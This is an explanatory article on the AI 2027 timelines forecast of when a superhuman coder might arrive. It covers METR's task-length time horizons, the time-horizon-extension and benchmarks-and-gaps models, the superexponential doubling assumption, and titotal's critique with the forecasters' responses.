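# The AI 2027 timelines model: forecasting when AI becomes a superhuman coder

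## What the forecast predicted and how it was made

The AI 2027 timelines model is a quantitative forecast of when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the programming in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the company's own engineers. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic, then at Harvard University and a part-time intern at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) named 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive. It also gave ranges of possible dates, and half of those ranges ran past 2050.

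The AI Futures Project published the forecast as background to *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier worked on governance at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder named Agent-3 in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which the authors equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain's algorithms then improve four times as fast as they would without AI help, and by the end of 2027 its AI outperforms people at every kind of mental work.

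Everything after March 2027 depends on that first step. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the forecast stops at coding because once AI does the work of AI research, each generation of systems may build the next one very quickly. The date worth predicting is therefore when that loop can start. A separate forecast covers what happens afterwards.

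The date in the AI 2027 story was largely settled before the timelines model was built. When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any mental work people can, was 2027. The model came late in the project, and Lifland said that by then moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. He described the model as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, so it is best read as a check on whether a date already in the story was plausible. Work on the model did change both men's forecasts. Early versions helped move Lifland's median for general intelligence from 2035 to 2032, while the argument behind the second of the model's two methods persuaded Kokotajlo to move his from 2027 to 2028.

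### What counts as a superhuman coder

Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company reaches the milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers, for example, would have to be able to run 30,000 agents on that 5%, and a task that takes its best engineer 30 hours would have to take an agent one hour on average. Speed is measured from the start of a task to its completion, so time an agent spends on failed approaches counts. The agents must also cover every researcher's area of expertise. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that the AI Futures Project expected AI companies to be using for automated research by that time.

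"Coding" here means implementing experiments. It excludes choosing which experiments to run, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a middling researcher at a leading company, but their definition did not require it.

Speed and price matter as much as skill. An AI that wrote code as well as the best engineer, at an engineer's pace and for an engineer's salary, would fall short, and the forecasters budgeted months of further progress for closing that distance alone. The company only has to have the system in-house, though. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that companies' internal systems would by then be between a week and six months ahead of their public releases, so outsiders might learn of a superhuman coder only some time after it existed. (Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project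 has forecast a different milestone, the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it.)

### Measuring AI by the length of human tasks

Forecasting a date requires a measure that rises towards the milestone, and METR had just published one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ranked software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tested how far up the ranking each AI could get. They called the result the AI's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

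They began with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), and the longest take up to 30 hours. Programmers and other specialists, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then did most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the length of the task; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Finally the team fitted an S-shaped curve to each AI's record:

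$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so the AI succeeds half the time.

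The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, the curve implies that an AI will still complete about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, or roughly every seven months. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% horizon and started from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also added the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

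An AI with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do two hours of an employee's ordinary work. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which real work rarely is, and the AIs did worse on the messier tasks. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. When METR tried the method on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A horizon based on newcomers' times therefore overstates how well an AI would compare with experienced staff, whom a superhuman coder has to beat.

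Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The forecast's starting point of 15 minutes lies within that range, so the speed at which AIs were improving there may overstate how fast they will improve later.

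RE-Bench is a benchmark made up of seven of METR's tasks. They are machine-learning engineering problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as making training code run faster. METR scores AI agents against human experts who had up to eight hours for each task.

### From judgements to a spread of dates

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The first, "time-horizon-extension", continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The second, "benchmarks-and-gaps", estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds time for the gaps between those tidy problems and real engineering work. Lifland gave the second model considerably more weight because it treats each gap separately, whereas the first combines them into a single guess about the required horizon.

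Both models depend on numbers that nobody has measured. For most of these, the forecasters gave an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 10% chance that it lies above. They then assumed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply instead of add. This distribution suits quantities that can't be negative and that a forecaster might easily get wrong by a multiple. For example, Lifland's interval for the time needed to make a capable coder fast and cheap enough was 1 to 48 months. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(1 × 48) or about 6.9 months, so each end differs from it by a factor of about seven.

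A Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into dates. Each run draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates when a superhuman coder would arrive given those values. Across thousands of runs, the share in which it arrives in a given year is the model's probability for that year. In benchmarks-and-gaps, the draws for the different gaps are correlated, on the reasoning that if huge codebases are hard for AI, vague instructions probably are too. Correlation makes high and low draws less likely to cancel out, which widens the spread of dates. Setting every input to its median instead of drawing at random can give a date significantly different from the median of the simulated dates, so the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists that result separately.

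The simulation also needs to represent what drives AI progress. Companies train their systems with more computing power, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Lifland prefers this scale to calendar time because the inputs will not keep growing at today's rate. Investment and hiring must slow at some point, while AI that helps with research would speed progress up. The April 2025 work uses a rougher version of this idea. Its benchmarks-and-gaps model measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, with half of that pace attributed to compute and half to algorithms, and lets the pace change over the simulated years.

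A disclaimer added to Lifland and Jurkovic's page in December 2025 states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is not enough evidence for a conclusive extrapolation. Running the simulation more times makes the output smoother, but the spread of dates still depends mostly on the ranges that a handful of people estimated.

### The April 2025 results

The table gives each forecaster's median year for the first superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

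| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of three forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits four people from the group, Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge, with forecasts for the project as a whole. FutureSearch predicted later dates than Lifland and Jurkovic did, largely because its forecasters thought the gaps were bigger. For learning to work without ready-made feedback such as software tests, FutureSearch allowed 18 months, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic 3.

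The medians attracted most of the attention, but the intervals are very wide. In the model that Lifland trusted more, the interval ran from December 2025, eight months after publication, to beyond 2050. That range includes both a superhuman coder arriving almost at once and none arriving for a quarter of a century.

The bottom row shows what the forecasters actually expected to happen. The two models assume no catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, a nuclear war or a severe solar flare, no slowdown that a government orders or the companies choose, and no serious disruption of supply chains. (Benchmarks-and-gaps does halve the growth of computing power from 2029, on the view that investment cannot keep rising as fast.) Each forecaster adjusted the model results by judgement to account for the excluded events, for geopolitics and the economy, and for the possibility that the models are wrong.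 All of them moved their forecasts later. Jurkovic and FutureSearch added a year to their benchmarks-and-gaps medians, and Lifland added two.

Lifland's two extra years seem to reflect distrust of the model more than fear of a war or a pandemic. According to the AI Futures Project's later account, Lifland gave some weight to the possibility that the model was muddled, had a poor framework or missed some factors, and some to other rough methods that pointed to later dates. The original page is slightly inconsistent about the exclusions. Its opening caption applies them to the whole forecast, but according to its summary, the bottom row includes geopolitics and macroeconomics.

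### Why the story says 2027

All three medians in the bottom row fall after 2027, so none of these forecasters thought a superhuman coder would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. They could still consider 2027 the most likely single year. Suppose ten runs of a simulation end in 2026, 2027, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036, 2045 and 2070. The most common year, or mode, is 2027, even though seven of the ten runs end in other years. The median, with five runs on either side, lies between 2028 and 2030. The average is close to 2035 because the two or three very late runs raise it.

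Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of later dates because a superhuman coder could not arrive before April 2025, when none existed, but could arrive decades later. The lognormal inputs are skewed in the same direction. For example, Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months for cost and speed gives a median of about seven months, a most likely value of around three weeks and an average of nearly 22 months.

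In May 2025 Lifland published the modes of the two original models: 2026 for time-horizon-extension and 2027 for benchmarks-and-gaps, which he preferred. The story's date was also 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that the story kept this date after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 because 2027 was still his modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying.

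A story has to follow one path, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. But Lifland worried that a story assembled from likely steps ends up too tame, and gave the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the more probable outcome every month will never include it, although it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. The plot will also tend to run early without the shocks that the models exclude, which would mostly cause delay.

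In the discussion that followed publication, one reader objected to the title. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, the forecasters' own medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so by their own estimates events would discredit the warning just before anyone needed it. The reply was that everyone who wrote the timelines forecast had a modal year of roughly 2027, and that the FutureSearch forecasters with the 2033 median had not written the story. The reply is right about the numbers but does not really answer the objection, which is about what people will take a year in a title to mean. The story also invited misreading by calling the course of events over 2027 "roughly our median guess" in an explanatory box. In context, the phrase seems to describe how fast AI improves during the year, but it is easy to read as referring to the year itself.

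In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the story's introduction saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. The confusion persisted when the group published new forecasts. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with a new date calculated from median inputs, which made the group's change of mind look larger than it was.

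## Extending the trend in task length to a superhuman coder

Time-horizon-extension is the simpler of the two models, and anyone can check its core with a calculator. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a fixed pace, the wait for a superhuman coder depends on three numbers:

$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{SC}}}{H_0}\right)$$

Here *H*₀ is today's horizon, *H*<sub>SC</sub> is the horizon a superhuman coder needs, and *T* is the doubling time. The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic then added a few months for making the coder fast and cheap, and took off about a month because companies have better models than the ones they release. (Their simulation also allowed for shrinking doubling times and for AI speeding up research, and both bring the date forward.)

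Every run of the simulation starts from exactly 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, points out that METR's chart shows clear error bars around this figure. The criticism is fair, but the effect is small. If the true figure were 7.5 or 30 minutes, the forecast date would move by one doubling, which is four or five months. Kwa and colleagues were less sure of any single AI's horizon than of the trend, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every system's horizon at once.

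Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was 1.5 months of working time, or 240 hours at 160 hours a month. Lifland's was 10 years of working time, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year.

### Choosing a doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic had three estimates of the doubling time to weigh. METR's tasks gave 7 months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, gave about 2.5 months from late 2023. The longest trend was the most robust and the recent ones were faster, so the forecasters settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. No formula produced the 4.5. (The median implied by the interval is slightly higher, at 4.7.)

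Kwa and colleagues described weaknesses in both of the faster figures. The 2024–2025 trend is based on only seven leading models. The task lengths for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' guesses at how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. For the easiest tasks, those guesses are much shorter than the time METR's contractors took, which makes the horizons of older, weaker AIs look too short and growth since then look too fast. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The bottom of Lifland and Jurkovic's interval therefore matches the SWE-bench Verified figure, which has the clearest bias.

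titotal had a broader objection. A forecast that runs for years needs the long-run doubling time, and a recent burst is a poor guide to it. Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has had many stretches of faster or slower growth that later gave way to the long-term trend. METR had a possible explanation for the burst: companies had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. It thought such training more likely to speed up the trend than not, but allowed that the first gains might be a one-time boost.

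The choice matters a great deal. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a 50% horizon of one month, the full trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029, while the 2024–2025 trend gave 2027. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a note explaining that the 4.5 months was meant "as a long-term trend". The note clarifies what the number represents, but titotal's question remains of why about a year of data should pull a long-term estimate so far below seven months. The forecasters' interval does allow for slower growth, since a lognormal curve fitted to it gives roughly a one-in-five chance that the doubling time is seven months or longer.

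The fast pace continued in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen as a compromise. The 2024 figure is much slower than the 3.5 months they had used for the recent trend, so the compromise turned out better than that estimate. But a year at the 2025 pace gives fewer than three doublings, and the forecast needs ten to sixteen. Forecasters still disagreed about the current doubling time in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland said the difference arose because he gave slightly more weight to a partial return to the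 older, slower trend.

### The plain exponential case

Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 240 hours is a 960-fold increase, or about 9.9 doublings, which take 45 months at 4.5 months each. Lifland's 20,000 hours is 80,000 times the starting point, which is about 16.3 doublings and 73 months. The table shows the same calculation for the ends of each forecaster's interval, and for METR's seven-month doubling time.

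| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at 4.5 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic, low end) | 6.0 | 27 | 42 |
| 1 month (Lifland, low end) | 9.3 | 42 | 65 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, median) | 9.9 | 45 | 69 |
| 2 years (Jurkovic, high end) | 14.0 | 63 | 98 |
| 10 years (Lifland, median) | 16.3 | 73 | 114 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, high end) | 23.2 | 104 | 162 |

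The date depends on how many times the horizon must double, so even very large disagreements about the required horizon lead to only moderate disagreements about the date. Lifland's median is more than 80 times Jurkovic's, but it makes the date less than two and a half years later. The choice of threshold can still move the date by several years, and a longer doubling time widens these gaps.

The model adds time to these totals for reaching the 30-fold speed and number of copies in the definition. Lifland estimated 6.9 months for this step, based mainly on falling prices. Epoch AI, a research group, had found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Results on RE-Bench suggested a drop of about 1,000-fold a year. For time-horizon-extension, the forecasters cut the estimate to 4 months, with an interval of 0.5 to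 30 months, because the AIs in METR's tests were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average and about five times faster.

The December 2025 corrections address a mistake in this estimate. Lifland had reasoned about speed and cost, but the definition concerns speed and the number of copies. Adding workers helps less than speeding them up by the same factor, so the corrected calculation treats a 30-fold gain in speed as equal to 900 times as many workers. The AI must also run 30 times as many copies, so it has to supply 27,000 times as much labour in total. Reaching that level would take about 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend and 1.9 years on Epoch AI's. The forecasters had halved their original estimate, and halving these figures gives an adjustment of 4 to 11 months, instead of the 4 months they used.

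The last step subtracts the lead that companies' internal systems have over their public releases, which the forecasters put at a median of 1.2 months. Together, the two adjustments add just under three months.

Counting from March 2025, a plain exponential extension of METR's trend then gives a superhuman coder in early 2029 with Jurkovic's medians and mid-2031 with Lifland's. Both forecasters' published medians for this model were in 2027, more than a year earlier for Jurkovic and about four years earlier for Lifland, mostly because they also assumed shrinking doubling times and AI speedups.

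### How long a task must a superhuman coder manage?

The required horizon is the weakest input because it isn't based on any direct measurement. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Jurkovic's median estimate is three doublings longer than that, and Lifland's is more than nine, so over half of Lifland's extrapolation covers task lengths on which nobody has tested an AI. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can easily extend the benchmark much further. Even if METR did, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with length as it has so far. It could level off for a stretch or rise steeply.

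There is no obvious human score to aim for either. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that people given a hard task usually get further with more time, whereas AIs tend to stall. People finish long projects by splitting them into stages, checking how each one went and changing the plan. Someone who can do this for a year can probably do it for ten, so there is no natural task length at which human ability runs out. METR used one month for its extrapolation, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. But METR was asking when AI might have large economic or dangerous effects, and a superhuman coder has to meet a higher standard.

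Lifland reached 10 years in two steps. He first considered real work, measuring a task's length by how long it takes the best people when they have strong incentives to finish quickly. He guessed that an AI would need a horizon of six months on such tasks, with an interval of one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI that fairly consistently completes six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

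He then converted that figure into a horizon on METR's tasks, which he thought would overstate AI's ability. The tasks come with clear feedback, which much real work lacks. The people METR timed were competent but not the best in the world. They were not always specialists in the task, and they had as little background as a new employee. METR had seen how much that background can matter when it compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code. Lifland also saw reasons for a smaller correction. On a project lasting months, a newcomer has time to learn the code, and some of METR's scoring rules are harsher than real life. On balance he multiplied the median by 20, which at 4.5 months per doubling delays the superhuman coder by about a year and a half.

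The uncertainty in that conversion explains why the top of Lifland's interval rose from 12 years to 1,200, while the bottom rose only from a week to a month. *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that he thought METR's tasks might be such a poor stand-in for real work that an AI would need a 1,200-year horizon on them before it could do a few months of an engineer's job. The 1,200-year figure is therefore an allowance for everything METR's tasks leave out, not the length of a project he thought a coder would have to complete.

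Jurkovic made no such conversion. By METR's method, the people who attempted the tasks had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might beat people at many coding tasks once it reached that horizon. He considered 10 years a sensible upper limit on the task length an AI would need to handle, and thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. His interval ran from 16 hours to two years.

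Neither of Jurkovic's arguments quite supports such a low threshold. The 90-minute figure probably reflects people giving up, since few will spend months on an artificial task for limited pay. *Beyond The Last Horizon* makes this point about METR's human results. Automating large parts of AI research with some human help would not meet the forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder. Lifland's figure accounts for more of the known problems with METR's tasks, but the size of his correction is a guess.

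Setting the threshold at 80% reliability is another judgement. METR's task lengths come only from successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they typically are. Partly for that reason, Lifland thought an AI as good and as well-rounded as the best people would score somewhat below 50%. Current AIs are much more uneven than people, which might call for a threshold of 90% or more. He expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven, and chose 80% partly because METR already published horizons at that level. The simulation doesn't model uncertainty about reliability separately, on the grounds that a wider range of horizons can account for it.

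The estimates still differed widely after another year of work. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, and Kokotajlo's median for the required 80% horizon was one year. Lifland's was 125 years, more than 12 times his estimate for the harder milestone a year before. In Kokotajlo's version of the newer model, with Lifland's doubling time already adopted, switching to Lifland's required horizon moved the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029. With a fixed 4.5-month doubling time, the same switch would have delayed it by about 31 months. In the newer model, later doublings go faster, so the forecast is less sensitive to the required horizon.

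Lifland thought that he and Kokotajlo disagreed partly about how reliable the AI has to be, and partly about how to measure jobs that many people do at once. For example, a piece of software that takes 50 engineers two years could count as a two-year task or a 100-year task. Kokotajlo also argued that the AI does not need to manage the longest tasks at first, as long as its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the work it faces. Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this argument.

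In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed the missing threshold among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and added that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland had made a related point in his AXRP interview. An AI that outperforms the best people at tasks of every length would have no length at which its success rate drops below 80%, so its horizon would in effect be infinite. If full automation requires an infinite horizon, the plain exponential case never reaches it, because a quantity that doubles at a fixed pace is always finite. Every date in the table above assumes that some finite horizon is enough. By August the forecasters were giving the most weight to a method that measures how much AI speeds up programmers.

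### Tasks that are easy to check

Using a single threshold also assumes that an AI has roughly one horizon for software work. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that the horizon depends heavily on how easily the AI can check its own results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software engineering tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks as of 1 March 2026. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and plausibly well over 100 times, whereas Redwood Research had expected a factor of about four. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, the horizon appeared to be two or three times shorter than on METR's.

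The estimate draws partly on two large software projects, each of which Redwood Research thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. AIs working almost on their own did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research problem, where results were also easy to check but good ideas mattered more, they made only the progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and just over a week. These are one researcher's judgements about a handful of projects, whose details the post does not give, so the factor of 20 is rough.

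There is, however, good reason to expect a large gap. An AI can write tests for its program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat the process thousands of times. A later test will probably expose a bad decision, so the decision does little lasting damage. Automatic tests also help companies train the AI, because companies can use them to score its attempts. When checking takes a lot of resources or depends on judgement, the AI often doesn't notice its mistakes, and more time doesn't help as much.

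Most AI research is harder to check. Redwood Research's example of easily checked work is writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, which an AI can test against a slower version known to be correct. A superhuman coder has to do this kind of work and also improve full-scale training runs, where finding out whether a change worked can take a very expensive experiment.

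Taken together, Redwood Research's estimates imply that the same AI's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on companies' ordinary internal work. That is between five and six doublings, or about two years at 4.5 months each. An AI could therefore pass a threshold such as Jurkovic's 1.5 months on one kind of task about two years before it did so on the other. By Redwood Research's reckoning, public models may already have had a 50% horizon of that length on easily checked work in March 2026, at a time when it still put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. (That was nearly double its previous estimate, partly because the AIs had done so much better than expected.)

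The same figures provide a check on Lifland's conversion from real work to METR's tasks. He multiplied by 20, while Redwood Research's comparison with internal company tasks suggests a factor of two or three. With the smaller factor, his six months of real work would become 12 to 18 months on METR's tasks instead of 10 years, and the date forecast by the plain exponential would be 12 to 15 months earlier. This check is rough because Redwood Research was describing 50% horizons on work that AIs could already attempt in 2026, while Lifland was allowing for projects many times longer.

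## The assumption that each doubling takes less time

In 45% of Lifland's simulation runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4 and the tenth about 1.7. This assumption is one reason the forecasters' medians fell in 2027, well before the dates that plain exponential growth gives.

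Forecasters call growth like this superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. In most of the other runs the doubling time stayed fixed, and in 10% of each forecaster's runs every doubling took 10% longer than the last. As titotal pointed out, countless curves are superexponential. The forecast described its curve in a sentence instead of giving an equation, and titotal worked out the equation.

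### How the horizon becomes infinite

Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, here 0.1. The time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *T*₀/α, however many doublings there are. Solving for *n* and putting the result into *H* = *H*₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time *t*:

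$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket reaches zero when *t* = *T*₀/α, and because the exponent is negative, the formula's result becomes infinite at that point. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, or in December 2028 counting from March 2025.

Beyond that date, the formula no longer gives meaningful horizons. When titotal used an online calculator to compute the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i. The simulation never reaches such values because it stops extending the trend once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. titotal accepted that the curve could be defensible as an approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for a curve that behaves so oddly.

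The table compares this rule with a fixed doubling time, starting from 15 minutes in both cases. It leaves out AI's help with research and the small adjustments for speed, cost and unreleased models.

| Required 80% horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic, low end) | 27 | 21 |
| 240 hours (Jurkovic, median) | 45 | 29 |
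| 20,000 hours (Lifland, median) | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, high end) | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | never | 45 |

The rule brings Jurkovic's date forward by about 15 months and Lifland's by three years. It also makes their disagreement about the required horizon much less important. Lifland's much higher median adds only eight months, compared with 29 months under a fixed doubling time. Under the rule, AI would reach a horizon of 1,200 years four months after reaching one of 10 years.

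The date in these runs therefore depends largely on α, which the original simulation always set to 0.1. titotal thought it "crazy" to include no uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland agreed in his AXRP interview that the choice had been crude. He said that 0.9, the ratio of each doubling time to the last, had just seemed roughly reasonable. The first doubling time did vary between runs. The forecasters' interval for it was 2.5 to 9 months, which makes the horizon infinite after 25 to 90 months.

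### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The expression *T*₀/α includes neither today's horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs. titotal concluded from this that even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029.

A Reddit user had already run a similar test on the simulation itself, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to cross a room. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, yet the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

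The formula explains most of this. Fifteen minutes is 60 billion times as long as 15 nanoseconds, so starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. At a fixed 4.5 months each, they would take more than 13 years. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the time to reach Jurkovic's 240 hours rises only from 29 months to just under 45. The early peak therefore hardly moves when the starting point changes, while the runs without shrinking doublings delay the median by years.

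In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that the test wrongly lowered the starting horizon without also lengthening the first doubling. In the project's view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, an AI with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. Its first doubling should therefore take longer, with the doubling time falling to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. On a graph, this shifts the whole curve to the right.

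In the nanosecond case, working backwards with α at 0.1 gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the AI would need around 160 years to reach a 15-minute time horizon.

This is a good answer to the charge that the curve is absurd. But it means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time should be changed together, whereas the simulation let users change each one separately. Lifland had made a related point in May 2025, when he wrote that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth. The reply also doesn't address the other half of titotal's complaint. Even with the curve correctly placed, the required horizon still makes little difference, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on a doubling time chosen as a compromise and a round number for α. The case for the rule has to rest on reasons to expect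 a curve of that shape.

### Can a time horizon be infinite?

METR made the main argument for the rule when it introduced time horizons. An AI that can reliably do any task human experts can, however long, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic were wary of this argument. In a passage that titotal quotes, they noted that METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people. As long as an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite, however far ahead of people it is. titotal observed that the forecasters had declined to endorse the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. By December they had changed their minds, and the AI Futures Project wrote that it should have given superexponential growth a probability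 of more than 45%. By August 2026 Lifland was giving it about 90%.

Some of the disagreement is about what the length of a task measures. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon would always be finite, even if it grew from 10 years to 10,000 and people could no longer measure it. titotal similarly argued that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and that a person could get a great deal done in a large enough finite number of years.

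Both objections treat a task's length as a measure of its inherent difficulty, such as the number of steps it contains. The AI Futures Project uses what it calls a human-relative definition, in which a task's length is the time it takes people who succeed at it. Under this definition, an AI can have an infinite horizon without being able to do everything, as long as it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks people can do, however long they take. The definition also ties the AI's time and computing power to the human work involved, so the AI gets more of both on longer tasks.

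On this definition, an AI with better long-task skills than people might succeed more often as tasks get longer. Or its success rate might fall but level off above 80%. In both cases the horizon is infinite. The AI Futures Project thought it possible but substantially less likely that the rate would drop below 80% at some extremely long but finite task length.

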